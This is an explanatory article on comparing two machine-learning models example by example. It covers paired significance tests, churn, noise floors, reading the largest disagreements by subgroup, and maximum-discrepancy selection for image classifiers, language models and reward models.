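# Comparing two machine-learning models by their largest disagreements and testing whether subgroups explain the gap

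## Two models on one test set: what the average gap leaves out

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers measure how well a model works by running it on a test set, a fixed collection of examples that were not used in its training and whose right answers are known. They score the model on each example, most simply by giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of these 1s and 0s is the model's accuracy.

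Most testing compares one model with another. A team runs a strong existing model, the baseline, and a new model that might replace it on the same examples, then prefers the one with the higher average. The analysis often stops there. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

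A higher average score doesn't show which examples the new model does better on, or why. A two-point improvement could come from small gains everywhere, or from a large gain on night photographs and a slight decline in daylight. Anyone deciding whether to put the new model into a car needs to tell those cases apart, which means looking at slices. A slice, or subgroup, is the set of all examples that share a property, such as "taken at night", or a combination of properties, such as "taken at night in the rain". A property is any feature of an example that someone can record without knowing which model did better on it.

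This section uses an invented test set of 10,000 photographs to show the arithmetic. A model is right on a photograph if it correctly names the main object.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 7,400 | 600 | 8,000 |
| Baseline wrong | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,200 | 1,800 | 10,000 |

The baseline has an accuracy of 80% and the new model 82%. A photograph that only the new model gets right is a win, and one that only the baseline gets right is a loss. There are 800 wins and 600 losses. The margin on a photograph is the new model's score minus the baseline's, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 when both models are right or both are wrong. The gap is the average margin over a set of photographs. On the full test set it is (800 − 600) / 10,000, or 2.0 percentage points, which equals the difference between the two accuracies.

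### Why the scores come in pairs

Another 10,000 photographs would give a somewhat different gap. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) quantifies this uncertainty by treating the test items as a random sample from a much larger population that nobody has seen in full. The gap on the test set is then an estimate of the gap in the population. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the true value, and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way should contain the population's gap for about 95 samples out of 100.

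The obvious calculation treats the two accuracies as separate measurements. A right/wrong score with accuracy *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the variances of independent measurements add:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.82 \times 0.18}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0055$$

This gives an interval of 2.0 plus or minus 1.09 points, but the two accuracies are not independent, because both come from the same photographs. Nearly any model gets the sharp, well-lit photographs right and fails on the most blurred ones. If the two models' mistakes were independent, both models would be right on 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6% of the photographs. In the table they are both right on 74%. An unusually easy batch of photographs therefore raises both accuracies and barely changes the difference between them.

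Working with margins takes care of this, since the analyst subtracts one score from the other on each photograph before averaging. The variance of the margin is the average squared margin minus the square of the average margin. Every win and every loss has a squared margin of 1, and together they make up 14% of the test set:

$$\text{Var} = 0.14 - 0.02^2 = 0.1396, \qquad SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1396}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0037$$

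The 95% interval is now 2.0 plus or minus 0.73 points, or about 1.3 to 2.7. That is a third narrower than the unpaired interval, without testing any more photographs. A team that tested each model on a separate sample would need about 22,000 photographs per model to reach the same precision.

A paired test requires each model's score on each example, not just the two published averages. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by the maintainers of inspect_evals, a public collection of tests for language models, sets out the paired and unpaired calculations and prefers the paired one. It describes leaderboards that rank models by averages alone as methodologically unsound. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-analysed a published 2024 table of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042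 questions, but had to use an unpaired test because only the averages were public. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons among the nine models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Chandrahas treats three as an upper bound, because a paired test would detect more differences if, as is plausible, the same questions tend to be hard for every model.

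The interval of 0.73 points either way also assumes that the photographs are independent. If the 10,000 photographs were 1,000 bursts of ten nearly identical frames, they would hold much less information than 10,000 independent ones. Miller gives a real example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error of a single model's score was 0.44 points when Miller treated every question as independent and 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages. The same correction exists for paired margins, and any test set that contains several pictures of one scene needs it.

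Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, studied 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models. This kind of regression can estimate both how difficult each item is and how accurate each model would be on the unseen population of items beyond the fixed test set.

### McNemar's test, and which version to use

An interval shows how large the gap might be. A companion test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether the gap could plausibly be zero. If the two models were equally accurate in the population, a photograph on which exactly one of them is right would be as likely to be a win as a loss. The 1,400 disagreements would then behave like 1,400 tosses of a fair coin, with about 700 wins and a typical deviation of 19. The actual count is 800. McNemar's statistic expresses the discrepancy as

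$$\chi^2 = \frac{(800-600)^2}{800+600} \approx 28.6$$

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, and a value of 28.6 or more would arise by chance about once in ten million tries. The calculation does not use the 8,600 photographs on which the models tie.

The exact form of the test makes no difference with this many disagreements, but it does when there are few. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a worked example with 20 problems, eight wins and one loss, a gap of 35 points. The chi-squared formula gives a p-value (the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good) of 0.020. Adding up the exact coin-toss probabilities gives 0.039. The mid-p test, which changes the exact method by counting only half the probability of the split that occurred, gives 0.021. The choice of test can change whether a paper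 reports a gap as significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), one pair of models on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, has a p-value of 0.049 by the chi-squared formula and 0.054 by the exact method.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A well-behaved 5% test should raise a false alarm close to 5% of the time in these scenarios. The exact test did so only 2.0% of the time on average, which means that it also misses many real differences. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. The plain chi-squared version came closest on average, at 4.3%, and exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 points. They advise using the mid-p test, or the plain version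 if small excesses are tolerable, and dropping both the exact test and the "continuity-corrected" one that many textbooks still teach. Chandrahas's library still uses both, with the exact test below 25 disagreements and the continuity correction above. For the invented test set, the correction only moves the statistic from 28.6 to 28.3.

Intervals have a similar problem. The formula behind the 0.73 points can fail badly on small test sets because it relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. If the two models never disagree on 100 photographs, every margin is zero, so the variance is zero and the formula returns a zero-width interval, even though 100 photographs can't prove the models identical. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, warns against the bell-curve approximation below a few hundred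 items. Its Bayesian alternative for paired scores uses the same four counts as the table above. It draws thousands of candidate pairs of accuracies, each with a candidate correlation between the models, weights each candidate by how well it fits the counts, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting weighted differences.

Arawjo tested this and a dozen other methods in simulations with 15 to 100 examples and recommends a simpler one, the Bonett–Price interval, together with McNemar's mid-p test. The Bonett–Price method adds two imaginary examples to the data, one win and one loss, and then applies the ordinary paired formula. For the 100 photographs without a disagreement, it gives a gap of zero plus or minus 2.7 points, which is much more sensible. In the simulations, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true gap 99% of the time at 15 examples and 97% at 100. Intervals from the popular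 bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data at hand, contained it 63% and 89% of the time. Those simulations included deliberately awkward cases, and the bootstrap did better on samples from real benchmarks, reaching 95% at 100 examples but still only 83% at 15.

On all 10,000 photographs, the Bonett–Price method gives the same margin of error, 0.73 points. The choice of method starts to matter for slices of the test set, which may contain only a hundred photographs. A slice of that size with the same proportions as the whole set would have eight wins and six losses, and its Bonett–Price interval would run from about −6 to +10 points.

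### How different two similar models can be

So the new model is better on average, and the test set gives a fairly precise estimate of the gap. But we can infer little from that gap about how similar the two models are. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* with a classifier that is 90% accurate and a replacement that is 91% accurate. In the best case, the replacement is right wherever the old model was and on one more example in every hundred, so the two differ on 1% of cases. In the worst case, their errors do not overlap. The replacement then corrects all ten of the old model's errors per hundred examples and makes nine new ones on examples the old model got right, so the two differ on 19% of cases.

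"Churn" is the share of predictions that change when one model replaces another, and it can matter a great deal to the people affected. Watson-Daniels and colleagues mention lending, where a more accurate new model may reject an applicant whom the old one would have approved.

Accuracies of 80% and 82% leave even more room for the two models to disagree. All three rows below describe 10,000 photographs with those accuracies, and the middle row is the invented test set.

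| Wins | Losses | Photographs where only one model is right | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 2% | 2.0 ± 0.27 points |
| 800 | 600 | 14% | 2.0 ± 0.73 points |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 38% | 2.0 ± 1.21 points |

The averages are the same in both rows. In the top row, the new model gets right every example the old model did, plus some that the old model got wrong. In the bottom row, the two models share no errors, and switching to the new model fixes 2,000 errors but introduces 1,800 others.

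In practice, the better of two models is often far from a pure improvement on the other. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, trained pools of classifiers on five small tabular datasets and kept the best performers, all within 5% of one another. The models in a pool disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of the validation cases, depending on the dataset. These figures overstate the disagreement between two particular models, because a case counted if any model in the pool differed from the rest. The study also examined where the disagreements fell. In a Boston housing dataset, it found one distinct cluster in districts with high crime rates, which the training data covered poorly.

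Language models show the same pattern. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* compares a Mistral model with Llama 3 8B on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences. One model alone was right on 121 questions and the other alone on 120, so the gap in accuracy is practically zero even though exactly one model was right on 241 questions.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared many language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found that models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Among models above 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%. These percentages are not directly comparable with a count of wins and losses, because they include questions where two models chose different wrong answers. Yang and Wang take the disagreement as evidence of systematic differences, since the models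 ran with fixed prompts and without random sampling. That rules out one source of noise, but a model also tends to disagree with a retrained copy of itself, so some of the disagreement may come from chance in training.

A more accurate model can give a worse result if its errors are concentrated in one group. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which an automatic annotator reads 10,000 patient records for side effects. The drug's true effect on those side effects was 1.0 on the study's scale. An annotator with 85.0% accuracy and purely random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. Another had 93.6% accuracy but missed side effects mostly in treated patients, and it led to an estimate of 0.37, which makes the drug look much safer than it is.

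### From the gap to an explanation

To find out where a gap comes from, the analyst first ranks the examples by margin, with the clearest wins at one end and the clearest losses at the other. The analyst then describes the examples at each end by simple properties, either by reading them or by using software that searches for slices. Night photographs may fill the list of wins only because they fill the test set, so the analyst compares each property's share of the selected examples with its background rate, meaning its share of the whole dataset. A property that stands out from its background rate is a candidate explanation. The analyst tests it by checking whether the gap inside the slice differs from the gap outside by more than chance would produce, then repeats the test on a holdout, a set of examples put aside before the search began. This matters because someone who tries hundreds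 of properties on one test set will almost certainly find a few that seem to matter only by chance.

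## Measuring how far one model beats the other on a single example

With right/wrong scores, all 800 wins in the invented test set have a margin of +1, so there is no largest win to start reading from. Ranking needs a score with finer steps. For any score *s* on which higher is better, the margin on example *x* is

$$m(x) = s_{\text{new}}(x) - s_{\text{baseline}}(x)$$

If lower is better, as with a loss, the analyst subtracts the new model's score from the old model's, so that a positive margin still favours the new model. Researchers also use "margin" for a property of a single model. The "logit margin" in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) is the difference between a model's scores for its top two answer options, and a small one means the model was unsure.

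### Three photographs and three rankings

An image classifier assigns probabilities that sum to 1 across the possible answers, and the probability it gives the correct answer can serve as a score. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero when the model is certain of the correct answer and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The log-loss margin is ln(*p*<sub>new</sub> / *p*<sub>baseline</sub>), so it depends only on the ratio between the two models' probabilities. In this example, a model counts as right if it gives the correct answer a probability above 0.5.

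| Photograph | Baseline's probability | New model's probability | Right/wrong margin | Probability margin | Log-loss margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.51 | +1 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0 | +0.009 | +2.30 |

The new model did better on all three photographs, but a different one ranks first on each score. Only A crosses the cut-off, though its probability changed by 0.02. B has by far the largest gain in probability. C has the largest improvement in log loss because its probability rose tenfold, while B's rose ninefold.

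Right/wrong scoring suits questions about decisions, such as whether a car brakes, where what matters is how many wrong answers became right. The probability margin suits the question of where the new model has learned the most. If the models pick answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, as language models often do, the margin is exactly the change in the chance of being right. Log loss suits a system that uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to combine them with other evidence, because giving the true answer a probability of 0.001 can then do much more damage than giving it 0.01.

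Log loss can fill the top of the ranking with examples that both models get badly wrong. If one model gives a photograph's label a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the margin is 6.9, three times that of C. Such a photograph may be mislabelled. Analysts often set a minimum probability to limit such margins, but the minimum also affects the rest of the ranking. A minimum of 0.01, for example, removes the margin on C.

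Whether an example counts as a win also depends on the cut-off. With many possible answers, most tests count a model as right if the correct answer is its most probable one. A probability of 0.45 may be enough for that, so B could also be a win. The log-loss margin and the win-or-loss result can disagree, as Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) noted in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*. Suppose the baseline puts 0.40 on the correct answer and less on every other, while the new model puts 0.45 on the correct answer and 0.50 on a rival. The log-loss margin is +0.12, but the photograph is a loss because the new model's most probable answer is wrong.

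For generated text, the nearest equivalent of log loss is the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that each model gives to the same fixed text. Sheng and Lu studied only models with downloadable weights because closed services do not expose the internal quantities used to compute such signals. They also note that a program can be fluent and highly probable and still fail its tests, so right/wrong scoring is usually better for code.

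Models that outline objects in an image are usually scored by intersection over union, because they have no single answer to assign a probability to. This score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If the baseline draws every outline two pixels too far to the left and the new model draws it perfectly, the baseline scores 80/120, or 0.67, on an object of 10 by 10 pixels, and the margin is 0.33. On an object of 100 by 100 pixels, the baseline scores 9,800/10,200, or 0.96, and the margin is 0.04. The same error therefore puts small objects at the top of the ranking. That is reasonable for measuring how much of each object the model found, but a distance in pixels is a better measure of how far off the outline was.

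Open-ended tasks, such as writing essays or giving advice, often have no answer key, so a judge (a person or another language model) compares the two models' answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, which amounts to margins of +1, 0 and −1. Alternatively, the judge marks each answer separately and the analyst subtracts one mark from the other. Marks from different judges are hard to compare. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts marked out of 10, Google's gemini-2.5-pro gave an average of 9.58 and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 gave 7.64 to answers from the same ten models. A judge's preference can also reflect something other than quality, such as length. Three judges preferred Qwen3-235B's answers to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which were 43% shorter. After Ayyagari adjusted for length, which model ranked higher depended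 on the judge and the method of adjustment.

### Stable margins and lucky ones

A win may not happen again. A language model that samples its words at random can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, and a classifier retrained from a different random starting point makes somewhat different mistakes. The expected margin removes this luck by averaging each model's score over repeated runs or trainings before subtracting:

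$$\bar{m}(x) = \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{new}}(x)] - \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{baseline}}(x)]$$

For right/wrong scores, the expected margin on an example is the new model's success rate minus the baseline's. If each model is right half the time on a photograph, the expected margin is zero, but the new model wins a single comparison 25% of the time and loses 25% of the time. If the baseline is right 10% of the time on another photograph and the new model 90%, the expected margin is +0.8 and the new model wins a single comparison 81% of the time. After one run of each model, a win on the first photograph looks the same as a win on the second.

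Averaging over repeated runs of a finished model shows how reliable that model is. When a team is choosing between two designs, averaging over retrained models is more relevant because it shows whether the method would give the same advantage again.

Estimating the expected margin of a single example takes many runs. With *K* runs of each model and success rates *p* and *q*, the standard error is √((*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *K*). For a photograph that both models get right half the time, it is 0.32 after five runs and 0.10 after fifty. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tests individual items with a method from clinical psychology, where it is used to check whether a patient's change exceeds the questionnaire's error. The analyst divides the change in an item's success rate by its standard error and treats a ratio above 1.96 as reliable. Chance alone produces such a ratio about one time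 in twenty, so hundreds of photographs in a set of 10,000 can still be flagged by mistake.

The expected margin also assumes that only one attempt counts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A has a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B's expected score is 50% and A's is 10%. But if a reliable checker can pick out a correct answer, as it can for a formal proof, A will solve every question with enough attempts, while B will still solve only half.

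### Splitting the variance

The total variance of the margin has one part that comes from the examples and another that comes from the predictions:

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(m)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x(\bar{m}(x))}_{\text{examples}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[\text{Var}(m \mid x)]}_{\text{predictions}}$$

The example variance measures how much the expected margin differs between examples, which is the variation that subgroup analysis is meant to explain. The prediction variance measures how much the margin on a fixed example changes between runs. With *N* examples and *K* runs of each model, the squared standard error of the gap is (example variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*, so more runs reduce only the contribution of the prediction variance.

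Wang estimated these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of language models on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. For two models of similar accuracy *p*, the variance of the margin was usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one model's score. The invented test set roughly follows this rule, with a margin variance of 0.14 compared with 0.16 for the baseline's score. The predictions usually contributed more of the variance than the examples did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two typical models at about 50% accuracy must be 8 points to be significant in a paired test, but only 2 to 4 points if the analyst averages over many answers to each problem.

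Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 79.7% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would reduce the variance of the score only by a factor of 1.34, so about three quarters of the variance came from the choice of problems. But they studied one model's score at a time, which includes all the variance from differences in difficulty between problems. Subtracting a second model's score cancels most of that variance. They also used a temperature of 0.3 (temperature sets how freely a model departs from its most probable next word, and at 0 it nominally never does). In Wang's data for one coding test, the examples contributed more of the variance at a temperature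 of 0.2 and the predictions more at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

### Measured noise floors

The simplest way to find out how much of a disagreement is due to chance is to compare a model with a rerun or retrained copy of itself. The disagreement between the two is the noise floor.

A model used as a judge can give different verdicts on identical text even at temperature 0. Ayyagari fixed gemini-2.5-pro to one version and had it compare the answers of ten models with those of a fixed reference model, ten times over. On average, two runs gave different verdicts on 4.94% of the 5,000 comparisons from the Arena-Hard test and 5.29% of the 8,050 from AlpacaEval 2, counting changes to and from a tie as well as reversals. Only about one comparison in eight ever changed, and those changed in about 40% of the pairs of runs. Rates for other judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.71%. Ayyagari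 suspects rounding differences when servers process requests in batches, but did not test this. Rerunning the judge never moved any of the ten models from ahead of the reference to behind it, so the noise matters much more for reading individual examples than for the overall result.

Agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, tend to be noisier. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two set-ups that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. At temperature 0, it nevertheless reports that 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail, as did 104 of 820 (12.7%) with a second model. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 test items five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

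Retraining a model can change many of its predictions while barely changing its accuracy. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained a small neural network ten times on each of nine chemistry datasets, each time on a fresh random resample of the training molecules, and compared all 45 pairs of copies for each dataset. Depending on the dataset, two copies differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. This baseline disagreement partly reflects which molecules ended up in each training set, so it should be higher than the disagreement from random starting points alone. Averaging five models cut the disagreement by 40% to 54% when they were trained on different resamples, but gave no consistent improvement when they were trained on the same one.

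*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their initial random values. Each was right on 78.3% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, yet they differed on 10.4% of them.

A noise floor of this kind is twice the prediction variance, because two runs of a model with success rate *p* on an example disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the variance of its score there is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose that retraining either model in the invented example would change 5% of the photographs from right to wrong or back. Each model then contributes 0.025 to the prediction variance of the margin, for a total of 0.05 out of 0.14. If the two models had identical success rates on every photograph, they would still disagree on about 500 photographs, compared with the 1,400 in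 the table. With the 10.4% that Yan and colleagues found, they would disagree on about 1,040. At either rate, many of the examples with the largest margins will be there partly by chance, because a lucky run can make a margin larger and move the example up the list.

Noise floors for whole scores are much smaller because most individual changes cancel out, but they can still be as large as a typical gap between models. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a test of repairing real software. A set-up's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. They warn that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, a test of counting objects in images, measured the noise floor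 before comparing models. They ran six models three times under three kinds of question, found a pooled standard deviation of 0.70 points, and treated any gap below 1.93 points as flat. A single threshold is convenient, but noise can differ greatly between models. On the plain version of the questions, the standard deviation was 0.61 points for GPT-6 Astra and 1.26 for Kimi K3.

### Churn and negative flips

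Churn, the share of predictions that change between two models, also compares them example by example, but it isn't a margin. It includes changes that make no difference to accuracy. In the invented test set, the 1,400 wins and losses are all changed predictions. The two models may also have given different wrong names to any of the 1,200 photographs that both got wrong, so churn is between 14% and 26%. Changes from one wrong answer to another, which Adam and colleagues call benign, have a right/wrong margin of zero.

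A negative flip, or loss, is an example that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip, or win, is the reverse. Published negative flip rates use different denominators, so they are not always directly comparable. Yan and colleagues divide by the whole test set, which gives 600/10,000, or 6%, for the invented photographs. Sheng and Lu divide by the examples that the old model got right, which gives 600/8,000, or 7.5%.

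Yan and colleagues also propose a relative rate, which divides the number of negative flips by the number expected if the two models' errors were independent. For the invented test set, the expected number is 0.80 × 0.18 = 14.4% of the photographs, so the relative rate is 42%. When they retrained a smaller ImageNet classifier without changing its design, the relative rate was 30%. By this measure, the new model loses only moderately more of the baseline's correct answers than a retrained copy of an unchanged model would.

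Negative flips are common in real updates. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of open language models, with average accuracy gains of 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 of the problems in the analysis, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu took one answer per problem from each model, so these counts include any flips caused by variation between runs.

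They also checked whether the old model had been unsure about the questions that flipped. When an MMLU-Pro question that flipped was paired at random with one that stayed right, the flipped question had the lower confidence score 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. Many of those losses probably resemble photograph A in reverse, where a tiny change in probability tipped the answer. On HumanEval the figure was 44% to 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the old model's low confidence is a poor guide to which programs an update will break.

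## Ranking examples by margin and reading the extremes

After ranking the examples by margin, the analyst takes the *k* examples at each end and, as a control, a random sample of about the same size from the rest. Someone then reads all three groups shuffled together, without knowing which group each example came from, and notes what the examples have in common. Otherwise, a reader who already suspects that the new model is better at night will notice darkness more readily in a photograph marked as a win.

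The control shows what ordinary examples look like, but comparing only the wins with it can mislead. In the invented test set, 8,600 photographs have a margin of zero, and both models are right on 7,400 of them, so a control drawn from the remaining examples consists mostly of easy photographs. The wins will look blurred and cluttered next to it, but so will the losses, because two good models seldom disagree about a sharp picture of a single object. A property that is equally common in the wins and the losses mainly indicates where the models disagree, so a property common in only one group is a better clue to which model benefits from it.

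The ranking usually has large margins in both directions, even when the average clearly favors one model. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change passed a significance test corrected for the number of questions. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average on a set of olympiad mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but while results reliably improved on 17% of the problems, they reliably worsened on 6%. All nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark had reliable changes in both directions. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent, so the shares of changed questions would probably be smaller on easier tests.

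### Choosing *k* and breaking ties

How large *k* should be depends on the purpose of the reading. A small sample is enough to discover what kinds of example are there. If 10% of the wins are reflections in windows, 30 randomly chosen wins have a 96% chance of including at least one. Estimating how common each kind is takes a larger sample. If 40% of the wins and 20% of the control have some property, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points with 30 examples in each group, so the analyst will often miss the difference. With 100 in each group, it is about 6 points. If the scores are graded, *k* also has an upper limit, because a large *k* eventually includes examples whose margins are no bigger than the noise floor.

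Right/wrong scoring leaves all 800 wins tied. Taking the first 100 in the file is a bad choice because files are often sorted by category or date, so those wins might all be dogs. The analyst can instead draw 100 at random or rank the wins by a second score, such as the probability margin. Ranking this way puts the clearest changes at the top, but it also favours examples on which the models were confident. Repeated runs give a more direct ranking, because a photograph that the new model wins in all five runs goes above one that it wins in two.

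A random draw also lets the analyst estimate the gap, which a top-*k* list does not. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) bases a method for checking model updates on the fact that an example adds nothing to the gap when both models give the same answer, whatever the right answer is, so only the disagreements need labels. Suppose the two models name different objects on 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs. These are the 1,400 wins and losses and 600 photographs on which both models are wrong in different ways. A random 200 of the 2,000 would contain about 80 wins and 60 losses, for an average margin of 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% disagreement rate gives the correct gap of 2.0 points.

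Among updates that needed labels, Balachandran's method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample of all examples. The argument works only for scores that depend on the answer alone. Log-loss also depends on the probability, so two classifiers that name the same object with different probabilities have a nonzero log-loss margin.

### The maximum discrepancy competition

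Ranking by margin requires knowing the right answers, which are expensive to collect. The maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition in *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) looks for informative examples before anyone has labelled them. It adapts an idea that Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed in 2008 for comparing models of human perception.

The team collected 168,000 photographs from Flickr, covering 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and ran eleven ImageNet classifiers on all of them. For each pair of classifiers, they then measured how far apart the two predicted labels were in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The distance is the sum of the weights on the shortest path between the labels, and links between general terms weigh more than links between specific ones. Two water birds, a drake and an American coot, are 0.0037 apart,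 while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart, although a simple count of disagreements would weight both pairs equally.

The team discarded photographs on which either classifier gave its answer a probability below 0.8, reasoning that a low-confidence mistake reveals little about how a classifier works. They also limited how many photographs with the same predicted label they selected. They then gave five graduate students the 30 remaining photographs with the largest distances for each of the 55 pairs, 1,650 in total. Picking one of 1,000 categories is hard for a person, so the students instead answered two yes/no questions about whether the photograph contained what the first classifier predicted and whether it contained what the second predicted.

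There were three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of photographs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers right | 32.9% | Usually a photograph with several objects, of which each classifier named one |
| One right, one wrong | 53.5% | A win for one classifier over the other |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | A weakness in each, but little about which is better |

More than half of the labelled photographs therefore separated the two classifiers, compared with 14% of all photographs in the invented test set.

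Wang and colleagues combined the results of all the pairs into one ranking. Its rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. VGG16BN and ResNet34 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 73.36% and 73.31%, but the competition placed VGG16BN two places higher, above ResNet101, which had an ImageNet accuracy of 77.37%. Reading the photographs also revealed patterns that the scores don't measure. Of the two best classifiers, one tended to name objects in the foreground and the other objects in the background. Some classifiers seemed to infer an object from its usual surroundings, such as a snorkel from an underwater scene.

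Wang and colleagues list four limits. The competition compares models only with one another, so it gives no absolute measure of performance. It assumes that all of them are reasonably good. The WordNet distance only partly matches people's sense of how different two things are, and the classifiers' probabilities are an imperfect measure of confidence. The team therefore recommends the method as a complement to accuracy. They also report that the ranking hardly changes once *k* exceeds 15, but they checked this against the ranking for *k* = 30, which includes the same top 15 photographs, so some of the agreement comes from that overlap.

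Other researchers soon applied the method to other tasks. *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2021) compares ten programs that outline objects in images, and *MDS-VQA* (2026) still uses a version of the competition to test models that rate video quality.

#### Language models and reward models

WordNet distance isn't defined for free-form text, so Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, compared answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each pair of language models, they picked the instructions to which the two gave the least similar answers. They tested eight models of the time on four kinds of task, with a pool of 30,000 instructions for each. Ten instructions per pair gave 280 comparisons for each kind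 of task, and 13 volunteers judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

The first selection was too uniform, with four of its ten writing instructions about poetry, so Feng and colleagues added a penalty for instructions that resemble those already chosen. Such a penalty or limit helps a reader see many kinds of failure, but it harms subgroup analysis because, if most of the wins really are poems, the selection will hide that.

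Feng and colleagues also checked the method on mathematics, using accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, to rank seven models for reference. The competition reproduced this ranking except that it swapped the last two models, while random selection put the second-best model fifth. Disagreement alone is still not the best guide to what to label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) tested a method that also learned from the labels collected so far. It found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest rival method on each dataset. On 17 of the 23 datasets, that rival was choosing the questions with the lowest agreement.

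Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, applied the idea to reward models, which score answers so that developers can train language models to give better ones. They gathered five answers to each of 1,000 prompts, had ten reward models score them, and put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For each pair of models and each pair of answers to the same prompt, the discrepancy is the difference between the two models' preferences. If one model favours the first answer by 0.6 and the other favours the second by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of models, 450 cases in all. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a set of 200 selected cases.

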